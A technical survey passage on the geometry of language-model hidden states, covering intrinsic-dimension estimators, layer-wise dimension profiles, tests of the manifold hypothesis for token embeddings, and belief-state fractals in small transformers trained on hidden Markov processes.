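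Two neighbours probe only the smallest scale in the data, where noise can hide the shape. A garden hose lying in loops on a lawn is three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness, looks like a line over a hand's width, and fills an area over several metres. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, therefore use a generalization called GRIDE, which compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. A ball with twice as many points has about twice the volume, so for large k the ratio is close to 2^(1/m). The exact density of the ratio μ is

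f(μ) = m (μ^m − 1)^(k−1) / (B(k,k) μ^(m(2k−1)+1))

where B(k,k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. For k = 1, this is TwoNN's law again. GRIDE picks the m that makes the observed ratios most likely. Cheng and colleagues tried many values of k and chose one where the estimate stayed level, between 16 and 128 for normal text. Halving or doubling k from there made little difference.

Linear measures instead start from principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. The participation ratio summarizes how evenly the variance is spread over these directions. Another summary is the entropy −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is direction i's share of the total variance. It equals log n for n equal shares, so its exponential gives a number of dimensions. For points on a circle, both summaries give two dimensions and TwoNN gives one. TwoNN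 can also give the higher estimate. A flat strip 100 units long and one unit wide has 10,000 times as much variance along its length as across it, so linear measures give barely more than one dimension, while TwoNN gives two if the points are much closer together than the strip is wide.

### The rise and fall across layers

In 2023, Valeriani and colleagues estimated how many dimensions the hidden states use at each layer of transformers for images and proteins, and of one language model on one dataset. According to Cheng and colleagues, that study found that the dimension rose to an early peak, then fell, and in some cases rose again.

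Cheng and colleagues extended this to five language models (Llama, Mistral, OLMo, OPT and Pythia), each with roughly 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and d = 4,096. They drew 50,000 different sequences of 20 words and punctuation marks from each of three text collections, recorded the last token's state at every layer, and estimated the dimension from groups of 10,000 states. The estimates were on the order of 10. In four models, the estimates peaked across layers starting around 6 or 7 and mostly ending by layer 20. In OPT, the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had a second peak near the last layer, but only in OLMo was it as high as the first.

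Two controls suggest that the main peak comes from learning. Shuffling the words kept the estimates low at all layers, and in Pythia, the peak grew during training. Cheng and colleagues also compared Pythia models 2,560, 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions wide, and found that the peak rose with model size but not in proportion to the width.

Cheng and colleagues argue that the peak is where a model first completes an abstract analysis of its input. They trained small classifiers on the states of each layer. Around the peak, the classifiers got worse at recovering a sentence's length and which words it contained, but were close to their best at detecting swapped words or an implausible replacement. Across the 15 combinations of model and text collection, next-token prediction tended to be better when the peak started at an earlier layer (a rank correlation of 0.65 between starting layer and prediction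 error). It also tended to be better when the peak was higher, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09). Both correlations are weak evidence because they rest on 15 points from only five models. An earlier study by Valeriani and colleagues located semantic information in the valley after the peak rather than at the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this disagreement to method, because the earlier study averaged the states of all tokens in a sequence.

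The shape of the profile depends on the task and on where in the layer it is measured. In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open models and measured the state at the last token, just before the answer. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 37, in models with widths of 768 to 4,096. The hump was clear in the vectors that the feedforward networks add to the residual stream, but estimates for the residual stream itself changed more smoothly, often in one direction. The logit lens began to give correct answers around or just after the hump, which Joshi and colleagues treat only as a correlation. A low dimension at the last layer weakly predicted accuracy within the Llama family, but not across all the models that beat the baseline.

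*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama 3 8B on 9,181 exam questions from 57 subjects and found a sharper peak. The estimated number of dimensions was 2.5 after the first attention block, reached 14 near layer 16 and dropped steeply over the next three layers. Putting five solved examples before each question raised the peak to 16.5, and fine-tuning the model on such questions raised it to 21. Llama 2 7B, the least accurate model in its family, had no peak.

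Mabrok's figure of about 20 dimensions comes from a different kind of sample, which pools the states at every token position of random Wikipedia passages, about 1,800 states per layer. The table lists the highest estimate at any layer after the embeddings.

| Model | Width d | Peak, TwoNN | Peak, MLE | Last layer, MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 19.2 | 23.1 | 11.2 |
| OPT-125M | 768 | 19.5 | 25.0 | 15.4 |
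| Pythia-160M | 768 | 21.7 | 27.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 20.2 | 27.0 | 14.7 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2,048 | 20.9 | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 14.1 |

The peak TwoNN estimates are 1.0 to 2.8% of the width and hardly change as the width almost triples. Mabrok takes this to confirm that the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. But the estimates for all six models used the same kind of text, the same small number of states and the same estimator, and any of these could keep the estimates near 20.

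### The tokens of a single prompt

Estimates that pool hidden states from many passages reflect both differences between texts and differences between tokens within a text. Viswanathan and colleagues made their estimates within single prompts, so these reflect only differences between tokens of the same text. They used four models with d = 4,096 and 2,244 prompts of 1,024 tokens from a mixed collection. For each hidden state, they compared the distances to its second and fourth nearest neighbours.

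The estimates peaked in early to middle layers here as well. They also rose without shuffling when Viswanathan and colleagues replaced random words in Wikipedia text with unrelated ones. Changing 10% of the words was enough for a visible increase, which typically levelled off once 40 to 60% had changed.

Intact prompts with a higher dimension tended to have a higher loss, or average surprisal. For OPT, the rank correlation was 0.69 when dimension was estimated with TwoNN. The relationship appeared from the early layers on. According to Viswanathan and colleagues, it appears this early because prompts with a high dimension in the middle layers tend to have one at the last layer too.

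For the last layer, they offer an explanation in steps. The unembedding is linear, so the dimension of the logits should match that of the states, and the two were correlated at 0.98 on a logarithmic scale. The dimension of the logits was in turn correlated at 0.6 with the entropy of the predictions in Llama, and average entropy is nearly equal to average surprisal. To explain the middle step, they consider a model that draws its next-token distribution at random, with equal chance, from all distributions over D tokens. Its expected entropy is

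1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D ≈ log D − 0.42

which is about 1.9 nats for 10 tokens and 4.2 for 100. More dimensions therefore mean more uncertainty in this example.

Entropy and intrinsic dimension are correlated in real prompts, but this is an empirical finding, and Viswanathan and colleagues say that a general proof is still missing. High entropy doesn't require high intrinsic dimension, because entropy describes a single distribution, whereas intrinsic dimension describes how the states differ between positions. For example, a model that made the same very uncertain prediction at every position could have high entropy with all its final states at a single point.

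The estimates contain usable information about a text. A linear classifier that received only the estimated dimension of Llama's hidden states at each layer distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 90 to 94% accuracy on three datasets, using prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens. For prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, accuracy fell to 60% on one of the datasets, partly because estimates from so few points are noisy.

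### Whether the dimension can rise at all

Schulte and Rügamer object that rising profiles can't describe the true dimension of the states. Their argument concerns Lipschitz maps, which multiply the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor L. Linear maps, the usual activation functions and the normalization steps are all Lipschitz, and so is attention if its inputs stay within a bounded region.

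If the share of the data within a distance r of a point falls as r^m for small r, the dimension at that point is m. Formally, the dimension is the limit of log(share)/log(r) as r goes to zero. A Lipschitz map with constant L sends everything within r of a point to within Lr of the point's image, so the new neighbourhood contains at least as large a share of the data as the old one. The factor L only adds a constant to log(r), which becomes negligible as r goes to zero. The new dimension is therefore at most the old one, so a Lipschitz map can't, for example, make a line fill a plane.

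The dimension therefore can't increase from one layer to the next. Published estimates do increase, so Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates differ from the true dimension by more than a consistent bias, and that comparisons between layers are unreliable too.

This argument has a gap for language models. The theorem assumes that the states measured at one layer determine those measured at the next. But a transformer layer's output depends on the states at all positions, and most of these studies measure only the last position. Suppose that, across a set of two-token prompts, the first state varies along a line segment and the second is always the same point. If attention adds a copy of the first state to the second, the second state also varies along a segment. The dimension of the set of second states rises from 0 to 1, but the dimension of the set of pairs stays at 1, as the theorem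 requires.

Real models do this routinely. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) includes a test in which 10,000 different Wikipedia contexts all end in the same noun. The paper's main model, Qwen3-8B, encodes position inside attention instead of adding a position vector, so the last position starts from the same embedding in every context. All the variation at later layers must therefore come through attention. When we consider the last position by itself, the theorem applies only to a layer's feedforward network.

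The last state's dimension still can't exceed that of the whole list of embeddings, but this limit isn't useful in practice. If the embeddings could vary freely, 20 tokens with 4,096 numbers each would allow 81,920 dimensions. With real tokens, the possible states can be listed, so the strict dimension is zero at every layer. Schulte and Rügamer's appendices don't adapt the theorem to a single position.

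The theorem also describes a limit at infinitely small distances, whereas an estimator uses the distances between sampled points. For example, if 1,000 points are spread over a strip of length 1 and width 0.0001, neighbours along the strip are about 0.001 apart, ten times its width, so TwoNN gives a dimension close to 1. If a layer stretches the width by a factor of 10,000, the strip becomes a square and TwoNN gives about 2. The estimate doubles even though the map is Lipschitz and the true dimension is 2 throughout. This effect must partly explain why estimates also rise in convolutional image networks, where researchers measure the complete output of a layer and the theorem applies directly. Schulte and Rügamer found this rise even among images of a single class.

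The theorem establishes that the estimates aren't dimensions in the strict mathematical sense. They describe how many directions vary noticeably at the scale of the sample, and that number can rise. Cheng and colleagues use the estimates in roughly this way, and say that dimension depends on scale in almost every real system.

### The spread of variance

Schulte and Rügamer also studied what affects the estimates, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts and three models with d = 4,096. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. This moves the ratios between them closer to 1, which raises the estimated dimension. Suppose a point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 1.1. These distances alone would suggest about 10 dimensions. If the next layer adds context in new directions, increasing every squared distance by 3, the distances become 2 and 2.05,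 and the estimate rises to 39.

The model's width is the same at every layer, so it can't explain why the estimate changed between layers. The average angle between states also hardly changed. The states did become longer from layer to layer, in step with the distances between them. But if every state grew by the same factor, the ratios of those distances would stay the same, so the growth can affect the estimate only if it is greater in some directions than in others.

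The entropy of the variance shares measures how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions. It rose and fell across layers in nearly the same pattern as GRIDE's estimates, including in image transformers and convolutional networks. Schulte and Rügamer therefore suggest interpreting changes in GRIDE's estimates across layers as changes in how evenly the variance spreads. They present the match as an observation and leave a theoretical explanation to future work.

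The match is less surprising given how distances vary in a Gaussian cloud. For two random points, the variance of the squared distance, divided by the square of its mean, equals 2 divided by the participation ratio. A cloud that fills all 4,096 dimensions but has a participation ratio of 20 therefore has the same relative spread of squared distances as a cloud spread evenly over 20 dimensions. The correspondence isn't exact for nearest neighbours, because their distances are the smallest in the cloud rather than typical ones, and with enough points TwoNN would detect the remaining dimensions.

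However, it is infeasible to collect enough points to keep neighbourhoods small. If 10,000 points evenly fill a ball of radius 1 in 20 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of the central point is typically about 0.63 away. Reducing this to 0.1 would take 10^20 points. The "local" neighbourhoods in these studies may therefore cover much of the data, and for points near the edge they extend into empty space, which violates the assumption of even density. Schulte and Rügamer tested TwoNN and MLE on 5,000 points from balls of known dimension. Both methods gave estimates that were too low, and the error grew drastically with the true dimension. Changing the number of coordinates in the surrounding space made almost no difference.

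Published values between 10 and 40 are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. They also aren't evidence that the hidden states lie on a curved surface, because a flat cloud with very unequal variances can produce similar values. A useful control would be to run the same estimator on random points with the same mean and variances as the hidden states. If it gave the same dimension, the estimate would add nothing to what a linear measure already provides.

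### Repeated final words

Two samples from the same model and text collection can give very different estimates. Osman and colleagues found that the estimate depends strongly on how many distinct words the prompts end in. They cut Wikipedia passages off at a noun in the fourth sentence and built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each. The datasets ranged from one final noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 different final nouns in one context each. They estimated the dimension by comparing the distances to the neighbours of rank k/2 and k, for k between 16 and 512.

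The effect occurs because states for the same final word in different contexts tend to be closer to each other than to states for other words, so they form clusters. The estimate describes how context changes a word's state while the neighbourhood stays inside that word's cluster, and how different words are arranged once the neighbourhood extends beyond it. Osman and colleagues call these the local and global regimes.

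The switch happens because each final word has a limited number of examples. If N examples are divided evenly among N/k distinct final words, each word has k examples. A point then has only k − 1 others with the same final word, so its k-th neighbour must have a different final word. For k = 128 and N = 10,000, N/k is about 78 words. The table shows which neighbours can share the final word.

| Distinct nouns | Examples per noun | 64th neighbour | 128th neighbour | Regime |
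|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | same noun possible | same noun possible | local |
| 100 | 100 | same noun possible | other noun | mixed |
| 250 | 40 | other noun | other noun | global |

The prediction has no adjustable constants, and it held for all six values of k. When Osman and colleagues plotted the estimate against k divided by the number of examples per noun, the curves for different k coincided, and the change occurred where this ratio was between 1 and 2. It was in the same place in eight models with up to 12 billion parameters. The MLE estimator and a dataset with several word classes gave the same pattern.

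As the number of distinct nouns increased, the dimension fell in the local regime and rose to a ceiling in the global regime. Osman and colleagues suggest that the local dimension fell because clusters with fewer examples cover fewer of the ways in which context can change a word's state.

Comparing the dimensions of two word classes can be misleading when the sample has far more examples per word in one class than in the other. Osman and colleagues compared nouns with prepositions in Qwen3-8B, using 10,000 examples of each class from ordinary text and k = 128. Nouns had a clearly higher dimension at nearly every layer. This doesn't show that nouns have richer meanings and therefore need more dimensions, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns, with about four examples of each, and only about 43 prepositions, with an average of more than 200 examples of each. The estimate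 for nouns was therefore global and the one for prepositions mostly local. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words from each class with 400 examples per word, both estimates were local, and prepositions had the higher dimension. This is plausibly because a preposition's state varies more with its context than a noun's does.

The same problem probably affects the other studies. Roughly one English word in twenty is "the", so among 10,000 sequences that stop at arbitrary points, several hundred end in "the", while many other final words occur only once. An estimate with k near 32 would be local for the common words and global for the rare ones, and its average would depend on the mix. Cheng and colleagues' shuffling preserves word frequencies, so a different mix of final words can't explain why their estimates fell. Multiple-choice prompts often all end in the same word, which would make an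 estimate local throughout. An estimate of 14 for exam questions and one of 40 for web text may therefore measure different things.

This criticism does not undermine the peak in the middle layers, because Osman and colleagues found it in both regimes. They also found a sharper second peak in the late layers, but only in datasets near the transition. In these datasets, the share of neighbours with the same final word declines (from nearly 1 to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the most varied ones), and the estimate moves from the local to the global regime partway through the network. They consider this second peak an artefact. The late peaks that Cheng and colleagues saw in ordinary text could have the same cause, but Osman and colleagues did not test OLMo, the model with the strongest late peak.

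## Tests of whether the points form a manifold at all

An estimator of intrinsic dimension returns a number for any set of points, including sets that aren't manifolds. If half the points lie on a plane and half on a line that pierces it, a single estimate for the whole set is between 1 and 2, although no point has a neighbourhood of that dimension. Methods that fit surfaces to data also always find some surface, so evidence for a manifold has to come from a test that the data could fail.

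### Counting the neighbours of each token

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) introduces such a test. The test counts the tokens within a distance r of one token's embedding, for increasing values of r. On a manifold of dimension m with evenly spread points, the count grows as r^m, so a plot of log count against log r is a straight line with slope m. If the slope changes significantly (p below 0.001), the test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token.

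A second version of the test allows the data to have different dimensions at short and long range. In a long, narrow strip, the count grows as r² until the ball reaches the edges and as r afterwards. The strip is a simple example of a fiber bundle, roughly a manifold with a small extra space attached in the same way at every point. In a fiber bundle the slope can fall as r grows but can't rise, so a significant rise rejects this hypothesis too.

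Robinson and colleagues applied both versions to GPT-2, Pythia-6.9B, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics. The last column of the table shows 0.1% of each model's vocabulary size, which is the number of rejections expected by chance with one test per token at this threshold.

| Model | Vocabulary | Manifold rejected | Fiber bundle rejected | 0.1% of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
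| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 50 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 50 |

The GPT-2 tokens that fail both versions include "laughable", "nuance", "affect", "wins", "donor" and the fragments "Xan" and "aunder". Robinson and colleagues suggest that the irregularities may occur because a token has several meanings, since "affect" and "wins" can each be a noun or a verb, and "aunder" completes "launder", which applies to clothes and to money. These few examples support the explanation only weakly, because many ordinary English words have several meanings.

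The number of rejections is surprisingly close to the last column. Robinson and colleagues say their p-values account for multiple testing. Nearly all the rejections are meaningful if the correction covers every token in a vocabulary, but most could be false alarms if it covers only the radii tested at each token. Even then, chance would not explain the strongest rejections. Across the four models, 48 tokens have p-values below 0.0001, about three times the 16 expected by chance, and the p-value for "Xan" is about 0.00000003.

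A rejection also doesn't prove that the points don't lie on a manifold. The test applies only at radii below the manifold's reach, which Robinson and colleagues estimated by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens. If the true reach is smaller than their estimate, the points could still lie on a manifold that bends sharply. Uneven density can also distort the result. Suppose tokens lie on a straight line, with 10 per unit of length up to a distance of 1 from the chosen token and 100 per unit beyond. The count rises from 20 at r = 1 to 220 at r = 2, a log-log slope of about 3.5, even though the set is one-dimensional.

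Robinson and colleagues also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much between tokens for a single manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of the small-radius estimates runs from 20 to 531. But high estimates are hard to interpret. In Llemma, the median small-radius estimate is 4,096, the full ambient dimension. A dimension that high would mean that the number of neighbours doubles whenever the radius grows by 0.017%, so the estimate probably reflects a sudden jump from almost no neighbours to many. At larger radii, Llemma's median is 11. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) also describes the tokens of a model with 4,096 dimensions as lying on pieces of at most 14 dimensions.

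All these results are about input embeddings. A token has the same input embedding in every sentence, but its hidden states also depend on the text before it. *Curved Inference* (2025) points out that an irregularity in the embeddings may or may not carry over to the hidden states.

### Whether context can repair an irregularity

Robinson and colleagues argue that lengthening the context can't permanently remove the irregularities. Let T be the set from which the token embeddings come. Prompts of w tokens are lists of w points of T, and they form the product T^w. By their Lemma 1, if X and X × Y are both manifolds, so is Y. Taking X = T^(w−1) and Y = T shows that if T is not a manifold, T^(w−1) and T^w can't both be manifolds. So at best, every second context length would be free of irregularities.

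The lemma is false as stated. R. H. Bing constructed a set called dogbone space by shrinking certain arcs in three-dimensional space to points. It is not a manifold, but Bing (1958), in *The Cartesian Product of a Certain Nonmanifold and a Line Is E4*, announced that its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. Taking the line as X and dogbone space as Y satisfies both conditions of the lemma and contradicts its conclusion. Edwards and Miller (1976), in *Cell-like closed-0-dimensional decompositions of R^3 are R^4 factors*, proved that a class of similar spaces also give four-dimensional space when multiplied by a line.

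The counterexample also affects the conclusion about context length. If T were dogbone space and T^w were a manifold for some context length w, then the same would be true for every longer context, even though T itself is not a manifold. This is because a manifold of dimension 1 or more is locally the product of a line and another space, and the product of dogbone space with a line is a manifold.

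The proof mistakenly treats the projection from X × Y to Y as a submersion, a smooth map whose derivative covers every direction in its target. This makes sense only if Y is already a smooth manifold. The lemma does hold under a stronger assumption, that X and X × Y are both smooth submanifolds of Euclidean space, while Y can be any subset of Euclidean space. The projection onto X is then a submersion, because moving along X with the point of Y held fixed already covers every direction in X. The points that a submersion sends to a single value always form a smooth manifold, and here they form a copy of Y. Robinson and colleagues test a hypothesis about smooth manifolds anyway, so the stronger assumption has little effect on their argument.

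Even the repaired lemma describes lists of input embeddings, not hidden states. A layer can remove irregularities from such a list or create new ones. The V-shaped graph of y = |x| has a corner, but a map that keeps only x turns it into a straight line without merging any points. Bending a circle into a figure eight creates an irregularity.

Their Theorem 2 relates T to the model's outputs. Suppose T lies inside a manifold of dimension b and the context has w tokens. For a "generic" transformer, any m outputs together contain a topological copy of T^w if m is greater than 2wb/d and no greater than w. For Mistral, the small-radius estimate of b is 48 and both w and d are 4,096, so m must be at least 97. The theorem therefore applies to 97 or more outputs taken together, not to a single next-token distribution. With the small-radius estimate for GPT-2, m would have to be at least 1,038, which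 exceeds the context length of 1,024. The larger-radius estimate of 14 does meet the condition. The word "generic" also allows exceptions, and nothing shows that trained models aren't among them.

A topological copy preserves crossings but not corners or cusps, which can be straightened without cutting or gluing. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with irregular tokens produce less stable responses, but leave the experiments to future work.

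### Are deeper layers smoother?

Mabrok accepts the result for the embedding layer but argues that the transformer's processing creates a manifold from layer 1 onward. The main evidence is that two dimension estimators, TwoNN and MLE, roughly agree in these layers, while MLE gives inflated values at layer 0.

Repeated words may be a simpler explanation for the odd values at layer 0. The sample contains every position in a set of passages, so common words occur many times. Pythia doesn't add position vectors to its embeddings, so all occurrences of "the" have the same vector at layer 0. The distances between them are zero, which can distort the results of any estimator based on nearest neighbours. In deeper layers, agreement between two such estimators doesn't rule out crossings, because a set of intersecting 20-dimensional planes would also give estimates near 20 at most points.

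Mabrok also fitted a flat patch to the neighbours of each state and found that only about 0.001% of the variance lay outside it. This may be weak evidence for smoothness, because with only about 1,800 states per layer, a "local" patch may cover much of the data. A fit this good over a wide area suggests that a few directions have nearly all the variance, which could equally be true of a flat cloud.

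Mabrok proposes estimating the dimension at several scales. If the estimate changes a lot with neighbourhood size, the data don't lie on a single well-defined manifold. Osman and colleagues found such changes in contextual states, where the estimate depended on whether a neighbourhood stayed within the cluster of one final word. By Mabrok's criterion, this is evidence against a single manifold, although uneven density could contribute to the changes.

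The remaining evidence comes from what Mabrok calls the expressibility gap. The margin of a hidden state is its highest logit minus its second highest. The gap for a threshold ε is the share of the manifold's volume where the margin is below ε, so no token is clearly the most likely. Mabrok proves that on a smooth, bounded manifold, under some regularity conditions, this share grows in proportion to ε when ε is small. This is because the states with small margins form thin strips along the boundaries between tokens' regions, and doubling ε roughly doubles the width of the strips and therefore their volume.

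Mabrok tested this by computing the share of text positions with a margin below ε in six models and plotting that share against ε on log axes. Linear growth corresponds to a slope of 1, and the measured slopes ranged from 0.87 to 1.12. Mabrok describes this as strong confirmation of the theorem.

But linear growth doesn't require a manifold. For any continuous quantity whose probability density is positive and roughly constant near zero, the share of values below ε grows in proportion to ε. If margins followed an exponential distribution with a median of 0.5, 6.7% would be below 0.05 and 12.9% below 0.1, a log-log slope of 0.95. A Gaussian cloud that fills all d dimensions or a set of crossing planes would also give linear growth, provided that the states neither avoid ties between tokens nor concentrate near them. The predicted slope is the same for every dimension, so it can't be used to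 estimate the dimension either.

The margins are still informative about predictions. Their median was between 0.49 and 0.64 across the six models, so at a typical position the top token was less than twice as likely as the second. The larger models had higher medians, but the 5th percentile was only about 0.04 to 0.06 in all six. Mabrok attributes these small margins to real ambiguity in language. These numbers can all be computed from output probabilities without any assumption about the shape of the hidden states.

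A second theorem gives a minimum for the average squared distance between a state and the token chosen for it. For a manifold of dimension k, halving this minimum requires a vocabulary 2^(k/2) times as large, or about 1,000 times for k = 20. The theorem assumes that the states lie on a manifold, so it can't be used as evidence that they do.

### Finitely many prompts, and inputs between tokens

Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection, arguing that hidden states strictly have dimension zero. This also follows from the definition of dimension at a point as the limit of log(share)/log(r) as r goes to zero, where share is the fraction of the data within distance r of the point. If a prompt has probability 0.001, the share around its state never drops below 0.001, however small r becomes. So log(share) stays bounded while log(r) goes to minus infinity, and the ratio goes to zero.

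If prompts have a maximum length, the hidden states are a finite set of separate points. Such a set is strictly a manifold, but it has dimension zero, so it has no directions to move in. Any claim about a curve or surface must therefore refer to a larger set that includes points between the states of real prompts, and it requires some reason to think those points are meaningful in the model's computation.

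In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) tested six models on inputs that no text can produce. In one experiment, they replaced a word's embedding with a mixture of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas". As the mixture shifted from apples to bananas, Llama 3 8B's answer to whether these things are red changed smoothly from "yes" to "no", while its answer to whether they are a fruit stayed "yes". When it was asked for their most common colour, "green" became the top answer partway between the two, as it did for some of the other models. When asked to repeat the mixed word, the models produced only tokens related to apples or bananas, so the mixture wasn't just close to some third word.

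Another experiment gave tokens a fractional duration. A token with duration 0.5 takes up half a position and gets half its usual weight in attention, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. When Llama 3 was asked how many fruits were in a sentence consisting of "apple" repeated four times, its top answer fell from 4 to 1 as the durations shrank. Over 200 counting prompts, the six models gave an average of 0.74 different top answers per repetition, or about three for a word repeated four times. A model that ignored duration would give only one top answer per prompt.

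The arithmetic of attention partly explains the counting result. If four tokens have identical keys and values, halving their weights makes them contribute exactly as much to the weighted sum as two tokens with full weight. Halving the duration of four apples is therefore close to using the ordinary prompt with two apples. The match is only approximate because real repetitions aren't quite identical inside the model, but it makes a correct count at half duration less surprising.

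The fruit experiment is the better reply to Schulte and Rügamer. Smooth change alone is weak evidence, because Nikolaou and colleagues showed that hidden states move smoothly with the input embeddings even in untrained networks. The sensible answers do need an explanation, but they don't establish that the hidden states lie on a low-dimensional surface. Moving an embedding along a line gives a curve of hidden states because the experimenter chose a line. If every vector of 4,096 numbers were a permitted input, the resulting set of hidden states could have thousands of dimensions. The experiment shows that the model can give sensible answers for inputs between token embeddings, but not which part of that space belongs to the supposed manifold.

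### Alternatives to a single manifold

The smallest departure from a single manifold is a union of separate manifolds, possibly of different dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence for this in image data, where pictures of different classes seem to occupy disconnected regions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) takes a similar position for language. It responds to the results of Robinson and colleagues by assuming only that a smooth manifold approximates the data within each small enough neighbourhood of related meanings.

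In a stratified set, pieces of different dimensions can also touch or cross. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) illustrates this with curves that cross at a point, plus one isolated point. *Unraveling the Localized Latents* (Li and Sarwate, 2025) looked for such pieces in language-model embeddings by training a network whose parts specialize in different inputs. The parts specialized by text source, and the pieces they found had different dimensions. This fits a stratified set, but a network built to divide its data will do so even if the data have no natural divisions. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) counted each point's neighbours within increasing distances in a game-playing model and also found clusters of different dimensions. It warns against averaging the dimension over all points.

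Practical methods often don't test whether the points form a manifold. *Manifold Bandits* (McKenzie, Hansen and Wang, 2026) repeatedly splits a model's representations of training problems into smaller groups, stopping when a group has a low TwoNN dimension and its points form one connected network of neighbours. This is useful for sorting problems, but a figure eight would also meet both criteria, and it is not a manifold at the point where it crosses itself.

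A third possibility follows from the idea that each hidden state is a sum of a few features chosen from a much larger collection, each with its own direction. With eight features in three dimensions and two active at a time, the possible states lie on 28 planes through the origin. Most of the space between the planes is empty, so the set looks spiky, and it isn't a manifold where the planes cross. In a real model, the number of active features would be larger and would vary, which would blur the planes but leave the same basic shape.

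These possibilities differ in how the dimension varies and in how far the midpoint between two nearby states lies from the set of states. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint between two points 0.2 apart is about 0.005 from the circle, and halving the separation to 0.1 reduces this to about 0.00125, a quarter as much. For two points on different lines near where the lines cross, halving all distances only halves the midpoint's distance from the lines.

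| Shape of the set | Dimension near each state | Error at the midpoint when the gap halves |
|---|---|---|
| One smooth manifold | Same everywhere | Falls to about a quarter |
| Separate manifolds | Constant within each piece | Falls to about a quarter within a piece |
| Pieces that meet | Differs between pieces | Only halves near a junction |
| Sums of a few features | Depends on how many are active | Only halves if the active features differ |

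Measuring this would take many more states near each point than existing studies have. One could collect a large number of contexts that end in the same word, record their states at a middle layer, and apply the neighbour-counting test to those states instead of the input embeddings. Running the same test on artificial points from a known smooth manifold, with matching sample size and density, would give the rate of false rejections. Retraining the model from a different random start would show whether the same words are irregular again.

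Even a very large sample might not reveal the pieces of a spiky set. If 20 of 1,000 features are active at a time, there are about 3 × 10^41 combinations, so two sampled states would almost never have the same active features. Each state's nearest neighbours would then lie on other pieces, and counting them couldn't give the dimension of its own piece. To test whether the states form such a set, researchers would have to identify the features, which is the purpose of sparse autoencoders.

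## Small models trained on processes whose structure is known

Tests of the shape of a model's hidden states are hard to interpret, partly because nobody knows in advance what shape natural text should produce. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing down a random process that generates tokens and calculating what an ideal predictor would need to track after each one, which gives them the expected shape. They then train a small transformer on the tokens alone and check whether that shape appears in its hidden states.

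### Updating a belief

The process is usually a hidden Markov model, which is always in one of a fixed set of hidden conditions. At each step it emits a token and either stays in its condition or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current condition. For each token x, a matrix T_x lists these probabilities: the entry in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x and ending in condition j when starting from condition i. An observer who knows the matrices but sees only the tokens can calculate how likely each condition is. This list of probabilities is the belief state, written as a row vector b. When the token x appears, Bayes' rule gives

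b_new = b T_x / (sum of the entries of b T_x)

The divisor is the probability that the observer gave to x beforehand.

The best-studied example, Mess3, has conditions 1, 2 and 3 and tokens A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024), which reports the founding experiment, uses a version that stays in its current condition with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token matching its new condition (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.85, and each of the other two with probability 0.075. An observer's belief starts at one third for each condition and becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075) after an A. If the next token is B, the belief updates as follows.

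| Condition | Old belief | After the possible move | Chance of emitting B | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.850 | 0.097 | 0.593 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.052 |

The products sum to 0.163, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. Order matters, since B followed by A would swap the first two probabilities. Because the three probabilities sum to one, every belief state is a point in a flat triangle, where each corner represents certainty that the process is in one particular state.

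### Why the beliefs can form a fractal

Only some points of the triangle are reachable. Suppose Mess3 moves to each of the other two conditions with probability 0.2 and emits its current condition's own token with probability 0.9. After an A, the probability of condition 1 is between 0.82 and 0.96, whatever came before. All beliefs after an A lie in a small triangle near corner 1, and those after a B or a C lie in similar triangles near the other corners. These three triangles don't touch. Each contains three smaller triangles, one for each possible second-to-last token, which don't touch either. Each earlier token divides the triangles again in the same way.

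As the texts get longer, the beliefs approach a fractal, a set with gaps at every scale, which lies inside a triangle. This set is not a manifold of any dimension. Every point has other points arbitrarily close by, so none is isolated, and no piece larger than a single point is connected, so no neighbourhood looks like a line or a plane.

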